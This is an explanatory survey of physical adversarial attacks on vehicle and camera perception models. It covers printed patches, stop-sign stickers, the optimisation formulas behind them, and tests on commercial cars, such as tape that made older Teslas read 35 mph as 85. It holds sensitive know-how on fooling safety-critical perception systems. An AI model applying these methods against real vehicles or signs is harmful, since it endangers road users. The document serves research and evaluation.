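# How physical adversarial examples are delivered to sensors: printed patches, altered objects and lasers

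## What a physical adversarial example is and how it reaches a sensor

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The first ones were image files. Researchers changed a photograph's pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a program that had recognised the picture correctly then mislabelled it. A physical adversarial example is a change to the physical world, such as a sticker on a road sign, a patterned shirt, an odd box on a car roof or a beam of light. The sensor records the altered scene and the model misreads the recording, without the attacker editing any data.

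Research on the subject deals mostly with road vehicles, surveillance cameras, face recognition and drones. The attacked models include classifiers, which name what an image shows, and detectors, which also find where each object is. The usual sensors are cameras and LiDAR, which measures distance by timing the return of its own laser light. One LiDAR scan produces a point cloud, a set of three-dimensional points. Many automated vehicles use sensor fusion, which combines data from several kinds of sensor into one account of the scene.

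An adversarial example does not change the model it attacks. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes it on this basis from poisoning, which corrupts the data a model learns from, and from backdoor attacks, which plant a hidden response that a chosen trigger later activates.

### From computation to decision

Wei, Tang and colleagues divide a physical attack into four steps. The attacker computes the alteration, manufactures it and exposes it to a sensor, and the model then makes a prediction from the sensor's output.

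To make an adversarial sticker for a road sign, an attacker starts with photographs of the sign, marks the area the sticker will cover, and runs the photographs through the model or a substitute for it. A neural network is a chain of differentiable operations, so the attacker can calculate for every pixel in that area whether a little more red, green or blue would push the output towards the wrong answer. The attacker makes a small change in the useful direction, calculates again, and repeats this many times. The result, still only a grid of numbers, is an adversarial patch, which is a pattern confined to one area and computed to change the model's output.

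A digital image can contain colours that no ink reproduces. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) measured this loss while designing patches for the roofs of vehicles seen from above. They printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours, and average chroma, the distance of a colour from grey, fell from 60.1 to 32.7. The printed colours were therefore about 46 per cent less vivid than the computation had assumed. Earlier work had usually penalised unprintable colours against a fixed reference list, regardless of the printer used.

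Limiting a patch to the duller colours a printer can produce does not always weaken the attack. Shrestha and colleagues compared two patches that shared all seventeen recorded settings and differed only in their colours. The patch in the printer's real colours did better against three of six segmentation models, which label every pixel of an image, and worse against two of four detectors. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) reports that the attacks on paper ballots that worked best as files were not the ones that worked best after printing and scanning, and that prints closer to the digital original were no more likely to succeed. Digital success rates are therefore a poor guide even to which of two attacks will be stronger on paper.

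Capture takes away more, and distance is the easiest loss to calculate. For a camera, the size of an object in the image follows from

$$\text{size in pixels} = \frac{f \times \text{size of the object}}{\text{distance}}$$

where *f* is the focal length expressed in pixels. Assume a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a road sign 75 cm across and a 10 cm square sticker on it:

| Distance | Width of the sign | Width of the sticker | Area of the sticker |
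|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 75 pixels | 10 pixels | 100 pixels |
| 20 m | 37.5 pixels | 5 pixels | 25 pixels |
| 40 m | about 19 pixels | 2.5 pixels | about 6 pixels |

At 40 m the whole sticker covers about six pixels, and any pattern inside it is averaged into a few colours. A car at 50 km/h covers the 30 m between the first and last rows in a little over two seconds, while the sticker's share of the image grows sixteenfold. The problem is worse from the air. The roof patches of Shrestha and colleagues had 256 cells along each two-metre side, but each image pixel covered 5.6 cm of ground, so about seven cells in each direction merged into one pixel. They blurred the pattern to match when computing it, because finer detail could not reach the model.

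Viewing angle also narrows the pattern in the image. A flat surface seen from 70 degrees off the perpendicular appears about a third of its full width. Sun and shade change brightness and tint, glossy prints reflect light, movement and poor focus blur the image, and the sensor adds noise. *AdvScene* (2026) treats robustness to this kind of variation as a central challenge of the field. This variation is why physical patterns tend to be large, coarse and easy to see, while digital ones can be invisible. A change too faint for a person to notice is usually lost when the camera captures the image. Wei, Tang and colleagues describe a trade-off between effect on the model, inconspicuousness to people and robustness to conditions, in which most methods give up some of one to gain another.

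### Expectation over transformation

Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio first demonstrated printed adversarial images in 2016, under conditions that avoided most of these losses. They photographed the printed page roughly square-on and used printed guide marks to straighten, crop and resize the photograph before passing it to the classifier, according to *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018). Other groups soon reported that such examples often stopped working when the viewpoint changed slightly.

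Athalye and colleagues moved the changes of viewpoint into the computation. Their method, expectation over transformation, looks for the one alteration that does best on average over many simulated viewing conditions:

$$\arg\max_{x'} \; \Big( \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y_{\text{target}} \mid t(x'))\big] \; - \; \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[d(t(x'),\, t(x))\big] \Big)$$

The symbols have these meanings:

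- *x* is the original image or surface pattern, and *x′* is the altered version that the attacker controls.
- *t* is one transformation, for instance "turn by ten degrees, darken a little, add noise". *t(x′)* is what the model receives after it.
- *T* is the distribution from which the attacker draws transformations, that is, the range of conditions the attack should survive and how likely each of them is.
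- *P(y*<sub>target</sub> *| t(x′))* is the probability that the model assigns to the wrong answer the attacker wants. The logarithm makes near-total failures very costly.
- 𝔼 is the expected value, the average over transformations drawn from *T*.
- *d* measures how different the altered and original versions look after the same transformation, and λ sets how heavily that difference counts against the attack.
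- arg max picks out the *x′* for which the whole expression is largest.

Suppose pattern A gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.99 from straight ahead but only 0.01 from the left and from the right, while pattern B gives it 0.6 from all three positions. An attacker who tests only from straight ahead would choose A. Over the three views, the average logarithm of that probability is about −3.1 for A and −0.5 for B. Leaving visible difference aside, an attacker who uses the formula would therefore choose B.

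No computer can average over every possible view, so the program samples a few transformations at each step, calculates how changing the pattern would change the result under those transformations, adjusts the pattern, and repeats with a new sample. The program must be able to differentiate each transformation, which is easy for rotating or darkening an image but takes more work for rendering a three-dimensional shape.

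In simulation, Athalye and colleagues altered 1,000 photographs, each towards a wrong class picked at random, and tested each under 1,000 random combinations of scaling, rotation by up to 22.5 degrees either way, shifting, brightness change and noise. On average, the classifier chose the attacker's class in 96.4 per cent of views and the correct class in 0.9 per cent. The figures are dated, since that classifier, Inception-v3, is from 2015, but the method is still in use. Shrestha and colleagues used it in 2026 with a simulated printing process among the transformations. They wanted vehicles to disappear, so they minimised the average score that the models gave to "vehicle" rather than raising the score of a wrong class.

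A wider range of conditions *T* requires a larger alteration, and if the range is wide enough, no alteration works. The method guarantees nothing for conditions outside *T*. For real objects, *T* is only an approximation because nobody can simulate all the physics, but a rough approximation was enough for the 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labeled a rifle.

### What carries the alteration

The attack medium is the physical thing that carries the alteration to the sensor. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK* (the title stands for "systematization of knowledge", the security field's term for a survey that puts a body of research in order), sort attacks on automated vehicles into three media:

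- Patches are patterns in the environment: stickers, graffiti, surface textures, altered text or colour.
- Three-dimensional adversarial objects include traffic cones, cardboard shapes, cargo on a roof, drones and reflective items. Some owe their effect to a computed shape. Others are ordinary things in an awkward place.
- Signal spoofers send a sensor energy that it records as if it came from the scene. Lasers belong here, and so do sound, electromagnetic interference, radio signals and false satellite-navigation signals.

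Khan and colleagues distinguish 20 attack methods across the three media. They count two methods as different when the medium, the part of the perception system under attack, or the physical principle differs.

Other surveys classify attacks differently. Wei, Tang and colleagues group them by whether the attacker intervenes on the target, in the camera, or in the space between the two. Most attacks are easy to classify by either medium or place. For example, a printed sticker on a sign is a patch by medium and a change to the target by place.

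A projected image is harder to classify because a false pattern projected onto a road sign looks like a sticker but leaves the sign unaltered when the projector is turned off. Khan and colleagues list such projections with the patch methods in one passage, but in another they distinguish them from stickers because they are signals. Wei, Tang and colleagues list projections under "light", and when they sort attacks by place, they put light-based attacks in the space between camera and target, although the projected pattern ends up on the target's surface. Wei, Pu and colleagues count projection as one of several "adversarial lights" in *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (2022), a survey since extended to include work from 2025.

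A translucent sticker on the camera lens raises the opposite difficulty. It is a print, so Wei, Tang and colleagues list it with the stickers, but its location makes it a change to the camera. Wei, Pu and colleagues group it with optical attacks, under disturbance of the camera's imaging. It fits poorly into Khan and colleagues' first medium, which they describe as patterns embedded in the environment.

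Projections and lens stickers are easier to describe if an attack's medium and its location are treated as separate facts. A projection is light that falls on the target, and a lens sticker is a print that sits on the sensor. The projection leaves no trace on a sign once it is switched off. The sticker moves with the camera and affects every frame it takes, whatever the scene.

### What the attacker knows and wants

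A white-box attacker knows the model's internals, including its structure, learned weights and therefore the gradients needed for the computation. A black-box attacker knows none of this and can at most feed the system inputs and observe its outputs. "Grey-box" describes cases in between, but its definition varies. For Khan and colleagues, it typically means knowing a model's architecture but not its weights, while Wei, Pu and colleagues extend it to attackers with access to the training process or the sensor hardware. In the vehicle literature, Khan and colleagues found that black-box attacks were largely confined to cameras, while work on LiDAR and radar relied on white-box assumptions.

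An attacker without access to a system's internals can send it many trial inputs and keep whatever brings the output closer to the goal, or compute the attack on a substitute model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also succeeds against the target. Transfer is hard to predict. Shrestha and colleagues computed their patches against two models, the segmentation model SegFormer-B0 and the detector RetinaNet, and then tried them on rendered images with nine other models. After subtracting the failures that an ordinary design of the same size also caused, the patches succeeded on 10 to 13 per cent of vehicles against SegFormer-B0. They succeeded on 49 to 60 per cent against DeepLabv3-R101, which was not used to compute them, but on less than 2 per cent against SegFormer-B2, a larger relative of SegFormer-B0. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) calls transfer the most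 critical remaining hurdle for practical attacks, arguing that better simulation of optics has largely solved the problem of robustness. That view of robustness looks optimistic, because researchers still have trouble with printed patches.

Attacks also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, while a targeted attack needs a particular one, which is harder. For detectors, it is more useful to distinguish hiding attacks, which make the system miss an object that is there, from appearing attacks, which make it report one that is not. Khan and colleagues add the "move-in, move-out" attack, in which the system still detects the object but tracks it in the wrong position.

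### How far a test can go

Published results come from tests of very different reach.

| Level of test | What the researchers do | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Data set | Insert the alteration into recorded images or point clouds | Manufacture, capture and any reaction of the vehicle |
| Simulation | Render the altered scene in software, sometimes with a simulated vehicle driving through it | Real materials, light and sensors |
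| Laboratory | Put a real print, object or light before a real sensor under controlled conditions | Speed, weather, traffic and the rest of the system |
| Research vehicle | Expose the sensors and software of a test car to the attack | Whether commercial systems behave alike |
| Product on sale | Test a system that customers can buy | Other products and later software versions |

The levels do not form a strict ranking. If a simulated car brakes when nothing is in its way, the test shows an effect on the whole system, which a laboratory test of one detector cannot show, even though the simulation involves no real light. System-level success means an effect on what the whole vehicle or product does, beyond one model's output. A vehicle sees a sign in many successive frames and may compare them with data from other sensors before it plans a movement, so a single misread frame may not affect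 how it drives. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026) likewise argues for evaluating the whole surveillance pipeline, over time and across sensors, rather than an isolated model.

Attack success rates also need care, because they can be a share of trials or a share of camera frames, and the two may differ widely. Suppose a car films a sign in 60 frames as it approaches and misreads it in the last 20. The attack succeeded in 33 per cent of frames, but the rate by trials is 100 per cent if one misread frame makes a trial a success.

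Judging a patch's effect also requires knowing what would have happened without the computed pattern. Shrestha and colleagues counted only vehicles that a model had found in the untouched image, and they compared each patch with an ordinary design of the same size. In a single run, the detector RetinaNet missed 5.3 per cent of these vehicles with one of the patches and 3.4 per cent with the ordinary design. Most of the patch's raw miss rate therefore came from having something on the roof.

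One laboratory test used photographs of printed decals on die-cast model vehicles, with object size and distance scaled down together so that the image stayed the same. The attack never succeeded. With so few trials, however, this ruled out only true success rates above 13.3 per cent, so the result was still consistent with the 12.1 per cent rate found in simulation. The decals may have stopped working once printed, or there may have been too few trials to observe a success.

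Many attacks are never tested in the real world. Khan and colleagues screened 124 candidate papers on attacks against the perception of road vehicles and kept 48 peer-reviewed studies from 2019 to 2025. By their count, only 15 of the 48 included real-world testing, and fewer still tried varied weather and light. They say this is because such tests need closed tracks, safety drivers and expensive instrumented cars, and because the common driving simulators have no built-in support for realistic physical attacks.

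The sample is also weighted towards attacks on the sensor's input, which appear in 41 of the studies. Seven studies involve attacks on later processing and six on the fusion of sensors, with some studies counted more than once. Sixteen papers propose defences for several sensors or their fusion, but Khan and colleagues object that such proposals often lack evidence that fusion would stop the attack in question. They respond with a coordinated attack on camera and LiDAR that makes a model detect a pedestrian who is not there, with a confidence of 0.74. They tested it by pasting pictures and points into recordings from KITTI, a public collection of driving data, and acknowledge that this leaves out sunlight, the saturation of the camera sensor and the difficulty of getting false points into a real LiDAR.

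## Stickers on a stop sign

The best-known physical adversarial example is a stop sign with a few black and white rectangles stuck to it. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) asked whether altering a real road sign could keep misleading a model as the camera approached, a question that Kurakin's group had left open. By the time the final version appeared in 2018, the paper had set off a dispute, because its models classified signs already cropped from the image, while a car has to find the sign first.

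### Two classifiers and five altered signs

The team trained two small neural networks to classify road signs from images of 32 by 32 pixels. The first, LISA-CNN, was trained on 17 kinds of American road sign and classified 91 per cent of its test images correctly. The second, GTSRB-CNN, was trained on a German collection and reached 95.7 per cent accuracy. The team had no German stop sign to experiment on, so it put images of American stop signs into that collection instead. For every test, the researchers cropped the photograph to the sign, shrank the crop and passed it to the classifier.

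The assumed attacker had white-box access to the classifier and could alter the sign, but had no access to the car's computers. The alterations were either posters or stickers. A poster was a full-size, slightly discoloured print of a sign that covered the real one. Stickers covered only part of a real sign and imitated vandalism, either as the words "LOVE HATE" or as plain rectangles that could pass for abstract art. All the attacks were targeted. For instance, LISA-CNN had to classify a stop sign as "Speed Limit 45", and any other wrong answer counted as a failure.

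### The objective, term by term

The algorithm, Robust Physical Perturbations, looks for the change δ to the sign's colours that makes this sum as small as possible:

$$\arg\min_{\delta}\; \lambda \lVert M_x \cdot \delta \rVert_p \;+\; \text{NPS} \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x_i \sim X^V}\, J\big(f_\theta(x_i + T_i(M_x \cdot \delta)),\, y^*\big)$$

The first term keeps the change small and within a chosen area. *M<sub>x</sub>* is the mask, a grid of ones and zeros the size of the image. Multiplying by it removes any change where the mask is zero, so the attack cannot rely on altering the background, which an attacker on the street does not control. The double bars measure the size of the remaining change, and λ sets the weight given to that size. An octagonal mask produces a poster, and a mask made of a few strips produces stickers.

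The choice of *p* affects how the algorithm spreads its changes across the pixels. With *p* = 1, it tends to alter a few pixels strongly and leave most alone. Eykholt and colleagues used this to find which parts of the sign the classifier depended on. They let the algorithm change any part of the sign, then placed the rectangular stickers where the changes were concentrated. The lettering had to follow the shape of the words, whether or not those areas mattered to the classifier.

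NPS, the non-printability score, comes from earlier work on printed spectacle frames:

$$\text{NPS} = \sum_{\hat{p} \in R(\delta)} \; \prod_{p' \in P} |\hat{p} - p'|$$

*R(δ)* is the set of colours in the pattern, and *P* is the set that a printer can produce. For each colour in the pattern, the formula multiplies its distances from all the printable colours. If a printer can produce only three greys, with values 0, 0.5 and 1, a pattern colour of 0.5 scores 0.5 × 0 × 0.5 = 0, because one of the distances is zero. A colour of 0.7 scores 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.042, and this penalty pushes the algorithm to move it towards a printable grey.

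The last term is the one that misleads the classifier, *f<sub>θ</sub>*. *J* grows with the gap between the classifier's output and *y\**, the label the attacker wants. The algorithm averages *J* over images *x<sub>i</sub>* drawn from *X<sup>V</sup>*, a varied set of pictures of the sign, and *T<sub>i</sub>* turns and scales the pattern to fit the sign in each picture. The averaging follows the same idea as expectation over transformation, but Athalye and colleagues simulated all the variation, whereas Eykholt and colleagues also photographed real signs from different distances and angles and in different light, 34 times for the posters. They argued that simulation alone can miss physical effects. In the final version they added random crops, brightness changes and distortions to the photographs.

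Early stickers appeared weaker in camera images than in the algorithm's calculations, so the researchers corrected them by hand. The published success rates therefore reflect both the algorithm and these corrections.

### Laboratory and drive-by results

The stationary test used 15 camera positions between 5 and 40 feet (1.5 to 12 m) from the sign. At 5 feet, the camera viewed the sign from up to 60 degrees off the perpendicular, and from 25 feet outwards it faced the sign straight on. For the drive-by test, the team filmed from a car that started about 250 feet (76 m) away and drove at up to 20 mph (32 km/h) through a mostly empty car park while a colleague held the sign. They classified every tenth frame of two such videos.

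| Alteration | Classifier | Label the attacker wanted | Laboratory images | Frames from the moving car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, whole-sign poster | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 15 of 15 | 100% |
| Stop sign, black and white rectangles | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 15 of 15 | 84.8% |
| Stop sign, "LOVE HATE" stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 10 of 15 | none reported |
| Stop sign, rectangular stickers | GTSRB-CNN | Speed Limit 80 | 12 of 15 | 87.5% |
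| Right-turn sign, poster with altered arrow | LISA-CNN | Stop | 11 of 15 | none reported |

Both classifiers failed, but the stickers for GTSRB-CNN were a separate design computed for that model, so the table does not measure transfer.

The 100 per cent figure is based on 15 photographs. In some of them the margin was small. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, LISA-CNN gave "Speed Limit 45" a probability of 0.37 and "Stop" 0.31. Over all 15 positions, its average confidence in the wrong label was 62 per cent, compared with 97 per cent in the right label for a clean sign. The 84.8 per cent figure is a share of frames, of which there must have been at least 33 to give that percentage. They came from two drives past one sign, so little can be inferred about how the result would vary from one street to another. The frames in which the attack failed were taken within about 5 feet of the sign, where, as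 Eykholt and colleagues point out, a car can no longer react. The classifier labelled an unaltered sign "Stop" in every frame.

### The objection of Lu and colleagues

Lu, Sibai and colleagues at the University of Illinois had doubts about physical attacks even before the stop-sign paper. For *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), they made adversarial versions of 100 stop-sign photographs to fool YOLO, a detector that finds and names objects in a single pass. They printed the images on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 m and 1.5 m, equivalent to a few metres from a full-size sign. YOLO found the unaltered signs in 65 per cent of the photographs from 0.5 m and 28 per cent of those from 1.5 m. The most effective of three attack methods reduced detection to 29 per cent at 0.5 m but left it almost unchanged at 1.5 m, at 27 per cent.

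The experiment supports a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title. All three methods computed the pattern for a single image, without averaging over views, so the effect would be expected to break down when the view changed, as it did. At 1.5 m the detector missed most of the clean signs, which left little room to measure an attack's effect. One of the group's results also went against the paper's conclusion. Some patterns computed against a classifier were coarser, and with one of these the recognition rate fell from 47 to 7 per cent as the camera moved back, while the rate for clean prints fell only from 67 to 30. Lu and colleagues left open whether someone could build a pattern that works from most viewpoints.

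Eykholt's team seemed to have built a physical adversarial stop sign. In response, Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on that team's pictures and videos, and both found the altered signs about as well as real ones. Lu's team reported this in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), but gave no detection rates because they thought the result was too obvious to need statistics.

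They offered several explanations. Cropping tightly to the sign and resizing the crop makes distant and near signs look much the same, so the claim that the pattern survives changes of distance was never really tested. A detector draws its own loose box around the sign, so the pattern lands in a different place each time. It also sees the surroundings and works at a higher resolution, so an attacker has more pixels to overcome. They added that no car needs a program that names neatly cropped signs, so fooling one is not a threat in itself.

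Adversarial images must be rare among the images a model receives, or the model would not be accurate. A pattern that fools a model across two angles and a range of distances requires a connected family of errors that matches how the sign's appearance changes as the viewer moves. Lu and colleagues saw no reason why a network's errors should be arranged this way, and thought it more likely that the cropping had removed the changes of view.

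The test with the two detectors was sound, but it tested only transfer. Eykholt's team had not optimized its patterns against YOLO or Faster R-CNN and had declared detectors outside the scope of its paper. The signs' failure therefore didn't show whether a pattern designed for a detector would work. Lu and colleagues acknowledged this and claimed only that nobody had yet fooled a detector with a physical object.

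### Attacks built for detectors

Two months later, part of the same Illinois group did so. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) used video frames of real approaches to compute whole-sign patterns against Faster R-CNN. Their results show how much printing can weaken an attack. The detector found the sign in only 1 of 110 frames when they pasted the first of three patterns into the video, but in 121 of 185 when they printed it and drove past, at least as often as it found an ordinary sign nearby (109 of 187). Only the third and most extreme pattern clearly worked in print, with 78 detections in 209 frames against 151 in 205 for the ordinary sign. Its success also depended on the background. The detector found a bright print of it in 1 of 35 frames in front of trees, but in 22 of 24 up close against the sky. Patterns confined to a small area mostly failed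 even as digital edits. Lu, Sibai and Fabry concluded that the step in which a detector chooses its boxes acts as a kind of natural defence.

Eykholt's team reported more success. It announced posters and stickers against YOLO in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017) and gave the method the next year. The difficulty is easiest to see in numbers. YOLO v2, the version under attack, divides the image into 19 × 19 cells and proposes five boxes for each, or 1,805 boxes in all. A classifier gives one answer to change, but a hidden sign has to stay below the detection threshold in every box. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, therefore replaced the last term of their objective with one based on

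$$L_{\text{hide}} = \max_{1 \le i \le 1805} q_i$$

where *q<sub>i</sub>* is the probability that YOLO v2 gives to a stop sign in box number *i*. Minimising the largest of these probabilities pushes down whichever box is currently most likely to give the sign away. Their first patterns failed as soon as the sign moved to another part of the image, much as Lu and colleagues had predicted. The team fixed this by placing and turning the sign at random during the computation.

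They filmed from 30 feet (9 m) until the sign left the picture, and counted the frames in which the detector missed it. Faster R-CNN then processed the same kind of footage as a test of transfer:

| Alteration and place | YOLO v2 (attacked model) | Faster R-CNN (transfer) |
|---|---|---|
| Poster, indoors | 202 of 236 (86%) | 189 of 220 (86%) |
| Poster, outdoors | 156 of 215 (73%) | 84 of 209 (40%) |
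| Stickers, indoors | 210 of 247 (85%) | 146 of 248 (59%) |
| Stickers, outdoors | 146 of 230 (63%) | 47 of 249 (19%) |

The transfer figures may overstate the attack's success. This copy of Faster R-CNN reported an object only when it was at least 80 per cent confident, so a modest loss of confidence was enough to count as a miss, and the paper gives no matching count for an untouched sign. A bigger problem is that the test begins at 30 feet. By the team's own earlier estimate, a car at 30 mph (48 km/h) needs at least 45 feet to stop, so the test leaves out the stretch of road where such a car would have to detect the sign.

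The same paper reports an early "appearing" attack, in which a detector finds an object that isn't there. From within 10 feet, stickers on a wall and a cupboard made YOLO v2 detect stop signs in 25 to 79 per cent of frames, depending on the video.

Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, tested an attack over a much longer drive towards the sign. They used expectation over transformation against Faster R-CNN and altered only the red part of the sign, so that people could still read the white letters. In a car park, they set a printed sign beside a real one and drove towards the pair from about 200 feet (61 m) at 5 to 15 mph. They made three drives, each with a different pattern. Across 1,217 frames, the detector recognised the real sign every time and the altered sign as a stop sign once. They counted any detection with at least 30 per cent confidence, which is a stricter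 test for the attacker than the 80 per cent threshold.

Making the detector mistake the sign for a specific object was harder than hiding the sign. The pattern meant to be detected as a person succeeded in 190 of 405 frames, and in nearly all the others the detector reported no object where the sign was.

The attacks transferred poorly and erratically to other detectors. Chen and colleagues ran seven other detectors on their 15 indoor photographs of each sign. With the untargeted pattern, six of the seven still found a stop sign in all 15 photographs. With the "person" pattern, the number of photographs in which a detector still found one ranged from 1 to all 15. Later in 2018, *Seeing isn't Believing* applied both hiding and appearing attacks to a newer detector, YOLO v3, on straight roads and at crossroads.

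### How the dispute came out

Lu and colleagues were right that the original stickers' high success rate on cropped signs did not carry over to detectors. The first attempts by Eykholt's own team against YOLO failed, confirming that a shift in position can stop a pattern from working. But test drives by Chen and colleagues contradicted Lu's broader suspicion that distance and angle would defeat any such attack. The detector drew its own boxes in full video frames, at changing distances, and still missed the sign almost throughout. Networks evidently do make errors that persist as the viewpoint changes.

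That success required a pattern over most of the sign's surface and full knowledge of the detector. The evidence for a few stickers on a real sign is weaker. They succeeded against the attacked detector in about 63 per cent of outdoor frames, all within 9 m, and against another detector in 19 per cent. None of these experiments connected a model to a vehicle's brakes. All the models date from 2018 or earlier, and the results cannot be assumed to apply to current driving systems without new tests.

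### Practical limits

The attacker has to reach the sign. Applying stickers takes only a few moments, but the strongest results came from covering or replacing the sign's whole face, which is more conspicuous. Anyone can inspect the alteration afterward, and it stops working when a road crew cleans or replaces the sign.

People can also see these changes. Eykholt and colleagues shaped their stickers like graffiti, hoping passers-by would ignore them, but ran no study to check. Chen and colleagues call their changes overt and expect that a person would probably notice them but not mistake the sign for anything else. They also printed fainter versions, which were less effective. In indoor tests, the detector mistook the bold "person" sign for a person from 13 of 15 positions, and the faint one from 2. *NaturalAE* (2020) objects that the patterns of its predecessors were still obvious to people.

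These experiments left the effects of weather largely untested. Eykholt's team did not control the lighting in its classifier tests and kept the view of the sign clear. In its later detector tests, the attack failed when poor light, long distance or a sharp angle blurred the pattern so much that only the sign's shape, general colour and lettering remained visible. Rain on the lens or dirt on the sign should have a similar effect, but neither Eykholt's team nor Chen's measured it.

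The attack's dependence on a particular model may be the hardest limit to overcome, since an attacker on the street rarely knows which software an approaching car runs, and an update can change that software. The car may also have other sources of information about the sign. Eykholt and colleagues mention stored maps of sign locations, but note that these go out of date and miss temporary signs. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), who set out to test commercial systems, observed that research on altered signs had long focused on academic models.

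## Altered signs tested on cars on sale

The traffic-sign recognition software in cars on sale is secret, so an attack on it has to rely on transfer from another model. The software also combines many video frames into one result, usually shown as an icon on the dashboard.

### Tests on single vehicles, 2019 to 2022

Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, describe what they believed was the first successful attack of this kind on a commercial system. They worked in the automotive security unit of the company Harman. At first they expected fewer than 5 per cent of the patterns computed on their own classifiers to also fool the car. Printing hundreds of full-size signs to find those few was impractical, so they screened the candidates on a television. They displayed about 1,500 altered speed-limit signs, photographed the screen from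 many angles and gave the photographs to a second classifier that had not been used to compute the patterns. A sign passed if it fooled this classifier in more than 90 per cent of the views in which the classifier read the unaltered sign correctly. About 100 signs passed, and the team picked a smaller set by hand for printing. The patterns used only shades of grey, so that people might take them for wear or sun damage.

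The team set up altered and ordinary signs around a test track in the Negev desert and drove a production car past them for several laps at 30 to 70 km/h. About 40 per cent of the altered signs fooled the car, and those signs did so on almost every lap. This percentage applies only to signs that had passed a screening, which removed more than nine in ten candidates.

The success rate also depends on how outcomes are counted. When an altered sign made the system freeze for about a minute, Morgulis and colleagues counted it as a success for the attacker. When the system didn't react, they counted it as a failure, because ignoring a suspicious sign is a reasonable response. But a driver who relies on the display would still miss the speed limit, and counting those cases as successes would have raised the rate.

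*Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), from the security company McAfee, describes a test on a Tesla Model S and a Model X, both from 2016 and both using Mobileye's EyeQ3 camera system. (ADAS stands for advanced driver assistance systems.) The researchers first put four stickers designed to fool a webcam classifier on a 35 mph sign, and the cars' cameras read it as 85 mph. They then removed stickers to see when the attack would fail. It still worked with one strip of black tape about 2 inches (5 cm) long, which lengthened the middle bar of the 3. The tape was not a computed pattern. It fooled the camera by making the 3 look a little more like an 8, though most people would still read it as a 3.

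In this test, the misread sign affected the car's speed as well as the icon it displayed. If the driver double-tapped the cruise-control lever, the car set its target speed to the limit it had read and began to accelerate towards 85 mph. The driver braked well before that, and the test ended at 50 mph, according to Stumpf (2020) in *Here's What's Really Going on in That Video of a Tesla*. Some press coverage, such as MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour*, reported the difference between the two speed limits as the speed the cars had gained.

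The attack succeeded at the system level, but only with the driver's double tap and, apparently, the first version of that cruise-control function. Stumpf points out that the cruise control still responded to a vehicle ahead, so the tape could not make the car drive into stopped traffic. Tesla used the EyeQ3 only in cars built between September 2014 and October 2016. McAfee could not fool a 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's latest camera, but describes this testing as very limited. Mobileye told the researchers that its newer versions dealt with such cases, but neither Mobileye nor Tesla announced plans to change the older system. Stumpf estimated that about 50,000 Teslas were vulnerable and that up to 5.7 million vehicles of all makes might contain the same chip. He knew of no similar test on the other makes.

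Two years later, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, reported attacks designed for detectors that process video. They tested an altered speed-limit sign on a vehicle described as brand-new in the University of Maryland's *Physical adversarial examples could deceive an autonomous vehicle's traffic sign recognition system*. The vehicle's make was not public, and the team tried each attack only once.

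### Four cars and thirty combinations

None of these tests could show whether an attack would work on cars in general. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) took up that question in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a paper for the 2025 NDSS security conference. They looked for published hiding attacks that had already transferred between models in the physical world and found three: the detector version of Robust Physical Perturbations, the attack from *Seeing isn't Believing*, and the attack by Jia's group.

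None of the three groups had released its code, so the team rebuilt the attacks from the papers and consulted the original authors. A bad copy could have made an attack look weaker than it was, but against the original models and at the original distances, the rebuilt attacks succeeded 60.5, 84.5 and 98.7 per cent of the time, compared with 63.5, 60.5 and 98.8 per cent in the papers.

The four cars were from 2023 or 2024. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, the researchers disclosed only that the four were among these five: Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. Car 1 recognised stop signs, Cars 3 and 4 recognised speed limits, and Car 2 recognised both, making five pairings of car and sign. The team computed each of the three attacks on two substitute models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, for a total of 30 combinations.

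The researchers drove past every sign three times at 5 mph (8 km/h) on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which was before passing a stop sign or while passing a speed limit sign. With unaltered signs, the cars displayed the right sign every time.

| Attack | Substitute model | Car 1, stop sign | Car 2, stop sign | Cars 2, 3 and 4, speed limit | Transfer rate in the original paper |
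|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Physical Perturbations | YOLO v5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 | 18.9% |
| Robust Physical Perturbations | Faster R-CNN | 0 of 3 | **3 of 3** | 0 of 9 | 18.9% |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* | YOLO v5 | 0 of 3 | **3 of 3** | 0 of 9 | 46.1% |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* | Faster R-CNN | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 | 46.1% |
| Jia and colleagues | YOLO v5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 | 89.8% |
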